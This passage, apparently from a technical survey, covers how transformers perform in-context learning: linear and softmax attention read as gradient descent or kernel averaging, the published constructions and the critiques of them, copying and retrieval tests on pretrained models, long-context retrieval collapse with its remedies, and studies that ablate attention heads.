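w·x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

This is a sum of the labels, each weighted by the dot product of its input with the new input. If xᵢ is the key, x the query and yᵢ the value, the dot product is the attention score. A linear attention head, which weights the values by the raw scores, without softmax, computes this sum.

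For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input 3, the scores are 3 and 6, so a gradient descent step at rate 0.2 gives the prediction 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. This is correct because both examples lie on the line y = 2x.

The rate of 0.2 suits only these inputs. With one input dimension, a single step reaches the best w if η = 1/Σxᵢ², which is 1/5 here. If the examples were (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same rate would give w = 4 and a prediction of 12, and another step would return w to 0. A linear head with fixed weights has a fixed rate, so it can be tuned to a typical context but will be wrong on others.

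More layers can reduce the error. In the construction of von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, each token holds an input and its label side by side, and one linear head per layer performs one gradient step. The head subtracts from each label the part that the step has explained, and the next layer works on what remains. With a rate of 0.1, the first layer of the example gives w = 1, which predicts 3 and leaves labels of 1 and 2. The second layer adds 0.5 to w and predicts 4.5, and the third predicts 5.25. Each layer halves the remaining error. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples instead of adding it up, which only rescales the learning rate.)

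### What softmax computes instead

With the same queries, keys and values, a softmax head returns

Σ yᵢk(xᵢ, x) / Σ k(xᵢ, x), where k(xᵢ, x) = exp(xᵢ·x).

Statisticians call this a kernel average, where the kernel k measures how similar two inputs are. In the example, the weights are 0.047 and 0.953, so the head predicts about 3.9. Larger scores would bring the prediction closer to 4 but never above it, because an average cannot fall outside the range of the labels.

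| New input | Correct label | Gradient step at rate 0.2 | One softmax head | Difference of two softmax heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 3.9 | 5.96 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.00 |
| −3 | −6 | −6 | 2.1 | −5.96 |

For the new input 1, the softmax head predicts 3.5 even though the context contains the example (1, 2). The dot product gives larger inputs higher scores, so it measures similarity properly only if all inputs have the same length.

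The last column uses a correction that von Oswald and colleagues describe. For small scores, exp(s) is close to 1 + s, so softmax gives every token nearly the same weight plus a small part that is linear in the score. Subtracting a head with the opposite scores cancels the equal weights and leaves the linear part. In the table, the two heads multiply the dot products by 0.1 and −0.1, and the output matrix multiplies the difference by 20. The factor of 20, like the learning rate of 0.2, suits this context and would be wrong for others.

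### Which algorithms a transformer can run

Some proofs cover layers closer to a standard transformer's than the linear head is. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) constructs a decoder with softmax and feed-forward parts that performs a gradient step on one example. The decoder needs a fixed number of layers, and vectors whose length grows in proportion to d, the number of input dimensions. Another construction updates the exact solution of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, to include one more example. It needs vectors with a length of order d². In both constructions, n steps need n times as many layers.

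Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, bounded the error over many steps. Their attention sets negative scores to zero and divides by the number of tokens instead of applying softmax. Two such heads with opposite signs recover the dot product, because max(s, 0) − max(−s, 0) = s. For ridge regression, three heads per layer are enough, and the number of layers is

2κ·ln(B/2ε) + 1, with the first term rounded up.

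κ is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest, B is the product of the size limits on the inputs and the regression weights, and ε is the permitted error. With κ = 10, B = 10 and ε = 0.01, this gives 126 layers, and halving ε adds about 14 more. The layers' errors add up without compounding because the loss is convex (bowl-shaped).

Bai and colleagues also construct networks that choose between algorithms. The best ridge penalty depends on how noisy the labels are. In their model it is dσ²/N, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and N is the number of examples. If there are as many examples as input dimensions, the best penalty is 0.01 for σ = 0.1 and 0.25 for σ = 0.5. A network that does not know the noise level can choose a penalty as a statistician would:

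1. It sets some of the examples aside for validation.
2. It runs ridge regression on the rest with several penalties in parallel, using separate heads.
3. In three further layers, it measures each fitted model's error on the validation examples and averages the predictions of the models that come close to the best one.

The resulting error's excess over the Bayesian optimum shrinks as the inverse cube root of N, so halving it takes eight times as many examples. The exact Bayesian answer would weight the penalties by their posterior probabilities, as in the task of choosing a lag, but here those weights are a complicated function of the data.

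Another construction selects the algorithm before fitting a model. A single layer with six heads tests whether each label is 0 or 1 and averages the results. If all the labels are 0 or 1, later layers run logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no labels. Otherwise, they run linear regression.

Bai and colleagues trained a single transformer on problems with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5. It came close to the Bayesian optimum on both and beat ridge regression with any fixed penalty. Networks trained on only one noise level did well on that level and worse on the other. The single transformer therefore adapts to the noise, but this is not evidence that it uses an internal validation set, because any method that infers the noise level would produce the same predictions.

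Bai and colleagues also prove that, for linear regression, the excess error from training on only n sequences is at most of order κd/√n. For κ = 10 and d = 20, reducing this bound to 0.1 takes about four million sequences, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest training loss, which gradient descent might not do.

### What small networks learn on regression problems

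A common test comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), by Shivam Garg and colleagues. Each prompt contains inputs with 20 random entries and labels from a new random linear function. Least squares is the best possible method for this task, and Garg and colleagues found that trained transformers predict about as well. One of the simpler methods they used for comparison estimates the function's weights w by averaging yᵢxᵢ, which is the result of one gradient step from zero.

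Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention head on problems with ten examples and ten input dimensions. Its loss was the same as that of one gradient step at the best learning rate. After they corrected for scale, the trained matrices matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. When they widened the range of the inputs beyond that of the training data, the trained head and the gradient step failed in the same way.

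Networks with two to five linear layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant called GD++, which also changes the inputs at every step. This changes the loss's curvature in each direction from λ to λ(1 − γλ)², where γ is a learned constant. With 25 examples, the curvatures ranged from about 0.1 to 7.7 across problems, and trained networks used γ ≈ 0.1. The change narrows that range to between about 0.1 and 1.5, which makes gradient descent faster because one learning rate suits all directions when their curvatures are similar.

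The match was weaker for more standard networks. A single softmax head could not reproduce one gradient step. Two heads came much closer, and their weights showed the subtraction described above. Von Oswald and colleagues also put inputs and labels in separate tokens, as in ordinary text. A two-layer network then learned to combine each input with its label in the first layer, much as an induction head's first layer copies the previous token. Its two layers matched only one gradient step, and it took about ten times as long to train. The network needed softmax in the first layer to learn this.

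Akyürek and colleagues trained ordinary decoders, and gradient descent was not the best description of most of them. They used inputs with eight entries and found three regimes:

| Number of layers | Closest standard method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, though the match is poor |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

With noisy labels, the predictions of a large network were closest to ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty.

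These matches do not show how the networks compute their answers. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the large networks' answers matched those given by the shortest one. For a single example with input (1, 2) and label 5, the vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0) all fit, and (1, 2) is the shortest. Gradient descent from zero ends at (1, 2) because every step is a multiple of the input. An exact formula for the shortest solution gives the same answer.

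Akyürek and colleagues trained small probe networks to read Σyᵢxᵢ and the least-squares weights from the hidden vectors. Σyᵢxᵢ became readable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12. That order is consistent with gradient descent, but also with computing the exact solution directly, which starts from Σyᵢxᵢ too. The probes had to be nonlinear to work well, whereas the constructions in the proofs store these quantities in a form that a linear probe could read.

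### The objection from language models

Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain only part of in-context learning, but they also conjectured that language models use similar mechanisms. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that the constructions depend on linear regression and on tokens that combine an input with its label. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, make the most detailed case against the conjecture. They distinguish two claims:

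- For a given task, there are transformer weights that make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent.
- For any weights that result from training on natural data, and for any well-defined task, in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent.

The constructions prove only the weaker claim, as do the experiments on small networks, which were trained and tested on the same kind of regression problem. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger claim may be too strong, since it covers every task and every model. Much of the dispute concerns claims of intermediate strength.

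Shen and colleagues first compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. At LLaMA's vector size, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the constructed query and key matrices would be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This difference is weak evidence against the construction, because rotating all token vectors, and the matrices with them, fills in the zeros without changing the outputs. They also point out that the constructed output matrix contains the factor η/N, so it would have to change with the number of examples, N. This objection applies to linear attention but not to softmax attention, whose weights shrink automatically as examples are added.

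Shen and colleagues next argue that in-context learning cannot be exactly equivalent to gradient descent on a batch of examples, because the order of the examples in the prompt affects a language model's answers, while their order in the batch does not affect the result of gradient descent. To measure the difference, they gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples from AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic, in ten different orders. The output probabilities varied much more than when they fine-tuned the model on the examples in different orders, even with optimisers that process examples one at a time.

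The argument rules out exact batch gradient descent, but a network that takes approximate gradient steps can also depend on the order of the examples. Under a causal mask, a stack of von Oswald and colleagues' heads updates earlier labels using fewer examples than later ones. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 5), a learning rate of 0.1 and two layers, the prediction for the input 3 is 5.70 in this order and 5.64 in the reverse order. This difference is small, so it may not account for LLaMA's sensitivity to order.

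The main experiment compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same examples. Shen and colleagues updated either all of LLaMA-7B's weights or the value matrix of one layer, over 200 passes through the examples. They then compared the ten most probable next tokens. On AGNews with four examples, the overlap between in-context learning and fine-tuning was smaller than the overlap between two in-context runs with the examples in different orders. In-context learning was also more accurate in most settings. Fine-tuning needed many more examples to reach a similar accuracy:

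| Dataset | Task | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | Topic of a news article | 42% | 69% |
| CB | Whether a text supports a claim | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of a film review | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 36% | 65% |

These results count against Damai Dai and colleagues' proposal that in-context learning works like fine-tuning the whole model. They test the constructions less directly, because in those the layers update a small model that exists only in the token vectors. Nobody knows where such a model would be in LLaMA, and Shen and colleagues could not search every subset of weights. They tried the value matrices because von Oswald and colleagues' construction stores the initial model there.

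Shen and colleagues suggest that a language model may use the examples mainly to recognise the task, and then rely on what it learned in pretraining. This would explain why eight examples help more in a prompt than in fine-tuning.

### Softmax attention as a gradient step in another space

Later work replaced some of the assumptions that critics had questioned. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) studied a single softmax head on classification, which is closer to predicting the next token than regression is. The inputs are unit vectors, and each class consists of the inputs closest to a hidden class vector. Every prompt has new inputs and class vectors.

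A classifier whose weights start at zero gives every class the same probability. One step of gradient descent on the standard classification loss then makes each example add to the score of its own class. In the linear version, the amount added is proportional to xᵢ·x. In the feature space of a kernel, the kernel replaces the dot product, so the amount is proportional to k(xᵢ, x).

For input vectors of length 1, the squared distance between an example xᵢ and the new input x is 2 − 2xᵢ·x, so the exponential of their dot product is proportional to a Gaussian kernel, which falls with distance. Softmax attention computes this kernel and divides by its sum over the examples. Dragutinović and colleagues treat the division as part of the learning rate, which becomes smaller when many examples are close to the new input.

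Each class then gets a score equal to c times the total attention weight on its examples, where c is a learned constant, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose c = 5 and there are five classes. If 80 percent of the attention goes to examples of class A and 20 percent to class B, the scores are 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and class A gets a probability of about 0.91.

Dragutinović and colleagues trained a softmax head on prompts with 100 examples, five classes and five input dimensions. On individual prompts, its loss and the probability it gave the correct class were almost the same as those of the constructed step. In some runs, the head learned a different strategy, in which it attends to the examples farthest from the new input and rules out their classes.

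One experiment compared a kernel step, using the best fixed learning rate, with the trained softmax head to see why softmax did better than linear attention. The kernel step was about as accurate but had a higher loss, because it could not be more confident on easy prompts than on hard ones. A softmax head with a fixed, poorly chosen kernel width did not do well, so the adjustable width matters too. The linear head had trouble with small classes, since many moderately close examples of another class can outweigh a few very close ones.

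This result also changes how to read the example with x = 1, 2. One kernel gradient step from zero predicts ηΣyᵢk(xᵢ, x), which is the kernel average, 3.9, when the rate η is 1/Σk(xᵢ, x). So both 3.9 and 6 result from "one step of gradient descent". Any kernel average fits this description, so we learn little from it alone about a trained head, as with the reading of attention as Bayesian averaging. The description is more informative with several layers, because repeated gradient steps correct errors left by earlier steps, which a single kernel average does not do. Von Oswald and colleagues similarly argue that the kernel view is limited to one layer.

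Averaging the labels in the context is enough if the new input has already appeared there with its label. Li, Duan and Liang (2025), in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, prove that gradient descent can train a softmax head to predict nonlinear functions in this case. Every input comes from a fixed list of K vectors, and the prompt has on the order of K³ examples, so each vector almost certainly occurs many times. During training, the head learns to put all its attention on copies of the new input and return their label. The theorem covers almost any function that does not change too steeply, because the head never has to estimate the function between or beyond the inputs it has seen. This method would not help with the input 3 if the context contained only 1 and 2.

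### Fitting a new function or recalling an old one

Shen and colleagues' suggestion that a model recognises the task resembles an idea studied in controlled experiments. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on D tasks, such as D random linear functions, and compared them with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the current task is one of the D training tasks and averages their predictions, weighting each task by its posterior probability. The generalising predictor allows for any task from the distribution that the D tasks came from. For linear functions with noise, the generalising predictor is ridge regression.

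For example, suppose the training functions were y = 2x and y = −x, and the prompt contains (1, 3) and (2, 6). For the new input 3, the memorising predictor returns about 6, because y = 2x is the closer of the two training functions. The generalising predictor returns about 9. Both are right on a prompt from y = 2x, but the memorising predictor needs fewer examples when the labels are noisy.

Wurgaft and colleagues varied D and training length on three kinds of task: linear regression, classification and estimating the proportions of coloured balls in an urn. On all three, the networks behaved like the memorising predictor when D was small and like the generalising predictor when it was large. At intermediate values, they generalised first and moved towards memorising with more training. Gibson and colleagues' experiments on Markov chains showed the same pattern.

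Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising predictor has a lower loss on the training tasks, but it is more complex because it has to store all of them. Early in training, the networks behave more like the simpler predictor, but as evidence accumulates, the lower loss outweighs the added complexity. A model of this trade-off with three adjustable parameters closely predicted the networks' outputs throughout training, including in conditions they had not used to fit it. The model also predicts that the time until memorising takes over grows faster than linearly with D, which they confirmed.

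The choice of training data is central to the dispute because a network that recalls its training tasks is not fitting a function by gradient descent in the prompt. Regression experiments that draw a new function for every prompt favour fitting, since they leave nothing to memorise. Natural text does not come divided into a countable set of tasks, so this framework does not directly predict what a language model will do.

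### When the examples resemble each other

Most of the regression studies also draw the examples in a prompt independently, whereas neighbouring parts of a text are usually related. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, analyse what happens to a simplified linear attention model when inputs close together in the prompt are correlated. If the new input is independent of the examples, ℓ correlated examples are worth only as much as

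ℓ·(1 + ρ)/(k₂ + ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the variance of the noise, and k₂ measures the strength of the correlations. It equals 1 for independent inputs and is otherwise larger.

Suppose the correlation between two inputs falls by a factor of e for every five positions between them. For 100 examples, k₂ is about 4.9. The 100 examples are worth about 22 independent ones with label noise ρ = 0.1, and about 34 with ρ = 1. Correlation reduces this number less when the labels are noisier, because even examples with similar inputs help to average out the noise. Letey and colleagues derived the formula for correlations that span a short part of the prompt, and in their simulations it could fail when the correlations extended much further.

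If the new input is also correlated with the examples, the error falls because nearby examples carry extra information about the new label. In the experiments, this gain was modest for linear attention and much larger for softmax attention, which can give most of its weight to the most informative examples. Linear attention, which matches gradient descent most closely, is therefore a poorer guide to how softmax networks behave when the data are sequential.

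## Tests on large pretrained language models

Pretrained language models have many more layers than most of the constructions need, and they are trained extensively on using the context. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, found that about 60 percent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a widely used training corpus, had appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token context. Large models might therefore avoid some limits of small networks.

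### Retrieving and copying in short strings

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) examined this possibility with ten tasks. In six retrieval tasks, the model reads a string and a query token, and must return the token immediately to the left or right of the query token in the string. If the query token occurs several times, the task specifies the first or last occurrence. In the string *c 8 r 5 r 5 r 3 r 6 r 0*, for example, the first *r* has the neighbours 8 and 5, and the last has 6 and 0. In four copying tasks, the model must repeat a string, with or without repeated tokens, forwards or backwards.

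The researchers took their predictions from C-RASP, a counting language. If a task has a C-RASP program, an idealised learner is guaranteed to generalize to longer inputs. When the query token occurs once, the steps of an induction head form such a program. The head uses the stored predecessor as its key and the token itself as its value. Swapping the two gives an anti-induction head, which finds the query token and returns the token before it, so retrieval to the left is no harder to express than retrieval to the right. When the query token occurs several times and the task is to retrieve from the first occurrence, the program also has to mark every position whose token has not appeared before.

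No C-RASP program exists for the last-occurrence task. Such a program could also tell which of two letters came last before any number of filler letters, which C-RASP cannot do. No C-RASP program can copy a string with repeated tokens in either direction.

Veitsman and colleagues gave these tasks to Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion, from Meta and Alibaba. The strings had 10 to 50 letters and digits, and most prompts included five worked examples. The table also shows a later experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on each task and tested it on longer strings:

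| Task | C-RASP program | Llama and Qwen, up to 50 tokens | Fine-tuned GPT-2, 101 to 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of the only occurrence | yes | fairly good to the right, worse to the left | perfect |
| Neighbour of the first occurrence | yes | poor, and worse to the left | perfect |
| Neighbour of the last occurrence | no | poor, and worse to the left | accuracy drops |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | yes | good forwards, worse backwards | perfect |
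| Copy, repeated tokens | no | nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards | accuracy drops |

The pretrained models departed from the predictions in three ways. Every model was better at retrieving the token to the right of a given token than the one to its left, with every prompt and length, although C-RASP gives no reason to expect a difference. The models did badly when they had to use a token's first occurrence, even though a C-RASP program exists for that task. They also copied strings with repeated tokens almost perfectly, a task that no C-RASP program can do.

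These departures do not refute the theorem, because it concerns inputs longer than those in training, and 50 tokens is short for a model trained on contexts of thousands. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the guarantee also applies only to transformers without position codes or with absolute ones. Llama and Qwen use rotary codes, which depend on the distance between tokens. But the results show that C-RASP is a poor guide to what a pretrained model can do when prompted, since a task can have a short program that the model does not learn in pretraining.

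The weakness in one direction also affects a practical task. Veitsman and colleagues gave models a log of 10 to 25 changes to a software project, newest first. The models had to list the changes in the log's order to undo them, and in reverse order to apply them to another version. Llama models listed them almost perfectly in the log's order but did much worse in reverse.

### What fine-tuning repaired

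The researchers trained a separate copy of the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 model for each task, using 45,000 to 100,000 strings of up to 100 tokens. During training they shifted the position numbers by random amounts to train the codes for positions up to 200 as well. On strings of 101 to 200 tokens, C-RASP predicted the outcome for all ten tasks. The gap between left and right largely disappeared, and accuracy on the first-occurrence tasks became perfect. Accuracy still dropped on the four tasks without a C-RASP program, even though the model had fitted its training data.

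This agreement is strong, but it comes from one older model fine-tuned on one narrow task at a time, and the researchers reported only runs whose training loss reached zero. This setup is close to the experiments with small networks. We cannot infer that the same fine-tuning would remove the gap the researchers measured in Llama and Qwen.

To find the source of the gap, Veitsman and colleagues blocked the paths inside attention heads that implement induction. Forward copying collapsed, while backward copying barely changed. Blocking the anti-induction paths had the opposite effect. In the fine-tuned models, blocking the relevant kind of path reduced accuracy to zero. Fine-tuning on backward copying had also strengthened the anti-induction heads. The researchers suggest that pretraining favours induction because predicting the next token requires it more often, but they did not analyse pretraining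 data to check this.

### Copying errors in 500-token texts

Pretrained models copied short strings with repeated tokens well, so Veitsman and colleagues looked for copying errors in longer texts. They generated 1,500 paragraphs of scrambled mock Latin, each about 500 tokens long, with some sentences repeated. They called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it at different places in the paragraph. When a copy went wrong, the error nearly always began right after an ambiguous token. One paragraph ended with *tempora magnam*. The model copied these words but then added *velit*, which had followed *magnam* earlier, and repeated part of the sentence.

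An induction head that matches only the current token would make this error, because it averages over everything that has followed *magnam*. A head that matches several preceding tokens would make it less often. The models continued correctly after most ambiguous tokens, so they probably use more than the last token. They also copied 500-token passages from recent research papers without a mistake.

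The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paragraphs contained only about 72 distinct tokens for Llama's tokenizer, 32 of them ambiguous. An ambiguous token has to occur at least twice, so these 32 may fill well over half of the 500 positions, in which case many errors would begin at them by chance. Veitsman and colleagues studied where errors begin, not how often they occur, so the experiment does not establish how unreliable copying is.

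### Finding one document among 10,000

The tests so far use at most 500 tokens, too few for dispersion to matter much. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests models with up to 10,000 documents in the context, almost a million tokens. Each document had a random four-digit code, and the model had to answer a search query with the code of the right document.

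Their model, BlockSearch, is a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights, which they trained on collections of 256 documents. For comparison, they trained a standard retriever from the same starting model and data. It turns the query and every document into one vector each and returns the document whose vector is closest to the query's. The table shows results for 400 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. The last two columns concern layer 19, where the model settles on the first digit of its answer:

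| Documents | Tokens (approx.) | BlockSearch correct | Standard retriever correct | Right document's share of the attention output | Queries where some head ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45,000 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 0.91 | 98% |
| 2,500 | 240,000 | 43.8% | 52.8% | 0.19 | 51% |
| 5,000 | 470,000 | 18.8% | 38.5% | 0.06 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 950,000 | 0.2% | 20.2% | 0.01 | 8% |

Between 500 and 10,000 documents, the norm of the attention output at layer 19 fell by only about a third, but the output's content changed almost completely. It came mostly from the right document at 500 and from the text of wrong ones at 10,000. At intermediate sizes, heads often still gave the right document their highest score even though the model answered incorrectly. With 5,000 documents, at least one head ranked it first for a third of the queries, while the model answered fewer than a fifth correctly.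 At 10,000, most of this signal was gone.

### How much of the loss the score gap explains

The score-gap formula separates two causes of this collapse: more documents and a narrower gap. With a fixed gap, using twenty times as many documents multiplies the ratio of stray weight to correct weight by 20, the same effect as narrowing the gap by ln 20 ≈ 3.0.

In the six layer-19 heads that did most of the retrieval, the right document had 82 percent of the weight with 500 documents. With 10,000 documents, it would have kept about 19 percent if the gap between its score and the others had stayed fixed, but it kept only 0.18 percent. The ratio of the weight on the other documents to the weight on the right one grew about 2,800-fold, an increase of 7.9 in its natural logarithm. The larger collection accounts for 3.0 of that increase and a narrowing gap for the other 4.9. Dispersion in the strict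 sense, where the scores stay the same and only the number of tokens grows, therefore explains less than half of the loss.

The architecture gives a clue to why the gap narrowed. In BlockSearch, each document's tokens attend only to that document, so its keys stay the same however many other documents surround it. (Its code did change with the size of the collection, but Gollapudi and colleagues checked that this hardly affected the scores.) Yet the right document's highest score fell from 25.3 to 13.9, so the query vector must have changed. It passes through earlier layers that read the whole collection, and stray attention weight in those layers probably blurs it before it reaches layer 19. Consistent with this, the layer's outputs for different queries became much more alike, and their typical cosine similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.90. A construction with a single selecting layer avoids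 this problem because its query does not depend on earlier selections.

Two further tests suggest that the collapse is not limited to Qwen3. A BlockSearch model built on SmolLM2, another small language model, collapsed sooner and showed the same loss in its attention output. Gemini-3-flash, a Google model with no special training for the task, fell from 95.0 percent with 500 documents to 16.2 percent with 10,000. The Gemini result is weak evidence for dispersion because the standard retriever, which does not spread softmax weight over the collection, fell by nearly as much, from 95.5 to 20.2 percent. Larger collections contain more documents that resemble the right one, which makes the task harder for any method.

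### Scaling the scores and shortening the list

Gollapudi and colleagues tried three remedies. One adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator. This multiplies every token's weight by the same factor, so it cannot raise the right document's weight relative to the others. With 10,000 documents, this remedy raised accuracy only from 0.2 to 2.5 percent.

The second remedy, Scalable Softmax, multiplies the scores by a learned multiple of log N. It raised accuracy to about 17 percent. At layer 19, however, it also raised the scores of competing documents, and the right document received only 1.9 percent of the weight. This was ten times as much as before, but far from the clean selection in the constructions.

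The third remedy reduces the number of competing documents. At layer 16, the model ranks all documents by attention score and keeps the top 256, the number it had trained on. Later layers attend only to these. Accuracy rose to 18.8 percent, and combining the shortlist with score scaling gave 20.0 percent, compared with 20.2 percent for the standard retriever. With 400 queries, a result near 20 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, so the three results are too close to rank.

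The right document was on the shortlist for 96 percent of queries, so most of the remaining errors come from choosing the wrong one among 256 plausible candidates. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the standard retriever reached 79.5 percent, the shortlist alone 78.5, and scaling alone 56.8. Adding scaling to the shortlist lowered accuracy.

Attention had a clear advantage on LIMIT, a test made of short biographies that list what people like, with queries such as "Who likes Joshua Trees?" The standard retriever has to fit the whole list into one vector, whereas attention can compare the query with each token separately. With 10,000 biographies, the combined remedy found a correct one for 13.5 percent of queries, compared with 2.9 percent for the retriever. The model's accuracy was still falling as the collection grew. Keeping 10,000 MS MARCO documents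 in the context also takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 20 megabytes for the retriever's vectors.

### Sparse alternatives to softmax

Gollapudi and colleagues' shortlist always has the same length. α-entmax instead lets the scores decide how many tokens get a weight above zero. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, the researchers trained language models with 420 million weights on contexts of 2,048 tokens, using the same data for each attention function. They then hid a short fact in longer texts and asked the models to find it:

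| Attention function | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Softmax with log N scaling | 99.8% | 92.0% | 75.2% |
| α-entmax | 99.8% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| α-entmax with learned scaling | 100.0% | 99.8% | 97.4% |

Sparsity alone was hardly better than softmax. α-entmax gives no weight to a relevant token that scores below its cut-off. The researchers note that scores tend to spread over a wider range in longer contexts, so a fixed scale can exclude too many tokens. In the best version, each head learns how strongly to scale its scores and whether to raise or lower that scale as the context grows. The heads learned quite different schedules, so a single rule for the whole network may be too crude. On a harder version of the test, even the best function found the fact only 25 percent of the time at 8,000 tokens.

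Computing every score and then discarding most of them saves little time. In *DashAttention*, Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) therefore apply α-entmax to short summaries of 64-token blocks. The model then runs ordinary softmax attention within the selected blocks, whose number varies with the query. They continued pretraining models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on 16,000-token texts and compared this method with two others that always keep a fixed number of blocks.

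At 8 billion weights, full softmax attention averaged 85.3 percent on RULER, a set of 13 long-context tests. DashAttention scored 83.6 percent while skipping about three quarters of the context, and the two methods that select a fixed number of blocks scored 78.9 and 55.0 percent. Choosing the number of blocks from the scores evidently helps. But the models were trained and tested at the same length, so these results provide little evidence about dispersion in longer contexts. The model trained with DashAttention scored highest, at 86.7 percent, when the researchers switched it to full softmax for the test. Some of the benefit therefore comes from how sparse attention changes training, not from zero weights at test time.

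### Disabling heads in large models

Other researchers have looked in large models for heads that behave like the constructed ones, then disabled them and measured the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the strongest induction head had little effect, but disabling more than three effectively removed the model's ability to detect patterns in its examples, according to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025). In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), three models had to predict artificial sequences with all their induction heads disabled. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. The one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way to use the context. Disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did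 little harm in any of the three models.

Tests of single heads can miss part of the mechanism. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much better a model predicts a block of random tokens when the block appears a second time, which isolates copying from the context. Five heads with the typical induction pattern accounted for only 60.8 percent of this gain. Nearly all the rest came from related heads, which the researchers had grouped with those five by analysing the weights. Each related head had almost no effect alone. In the constructions, however, each head has a separate job, and removing it breaks the algorithm.

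Retrieval heads are a broader category. Researchers usually find them by hiding a short passage, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asking the model about the needle. A head counts as retrieving when it gives its highest attention weight to a needle token that the model then writes. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that this criterion can miss heads that help the model paraphrase the passage or reason about it.

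The set of active retrieval heads changes from one token to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that about 13 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B were active at a typical step, but 238 were active at least once. Disabling the heads active at each step nearly eliminated correct answers, while disabling the same number from a fixed list of the best retrievers reduced accuracy much less. When the researchers disabled more of the active heads, several from the fixed list took over, but accuracy still fell from 100 percent to zero by the time 20 were disabled.

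The design of this experiment partly guarantees its result. Lin and colleagues ran the model once, identified the heads that had attended to the token it was about to copy, and disabled those heads. Disabling them should harm copying whether or not they are specialised for it. The experiment does show that the information mostly passes through a small and changing group of heads, and that the other heads do not fully replace them.

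Some studies compare the selected heads with random ones. *HeadMem* (2026) reports that disabling one particular head lowered the score on a test of 32,000 tokens by 16.9 points and disabling another lowered it by 10.3, while disabling any one of six others lowered it by no more than 0.8. A single random set is a poor control because it may include an important head, and disabling the set can then lower the score as much as disabling the selected heads. *HeadMem* therefore compares the selected heads with many random sets.

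The length of the context also affects which heads researchers find. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), which studies a Qwen model that reads text and images, the heads found at 8,000 tokens only partly overlapped with those found at 128,000. Disabling either set still broke retrieval at the other length. Disabling the 8,000-token set reduced accuracy on contexts of 100,000 tokens or more to 9.1 percent for text and zero for images.

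Attention heads also specialize differently in different models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy the meaning of a word, for instance to translate it. Disabling the token-copying heads did not change Llama-2-7b's ability to give synonyms, but it damaged Pythia-6.9b's ability to translate and to give synonyms and antonyms. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of head may not yet have separated in Pythia because it was trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion or more for the other models. Pythia also differs from those models in other ways, so this explanation remains a guess.

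### When data, prompts and architecture vary together

It is hard to tell why existing models perform differently, because they often differ in several ways at once. Llama and Qwen have different training data, tokenizers and sizes, and any of these differences could explain why Qwen models got at most 10 percent of the software-log tasks right, even with only five changes to list. Veitsman and colleagues also did not know how long the relevant sequences in the pretraining data were, so it is unclear which inputs count as longer than those in training. The C-RASP predictions are about these longer inputs.

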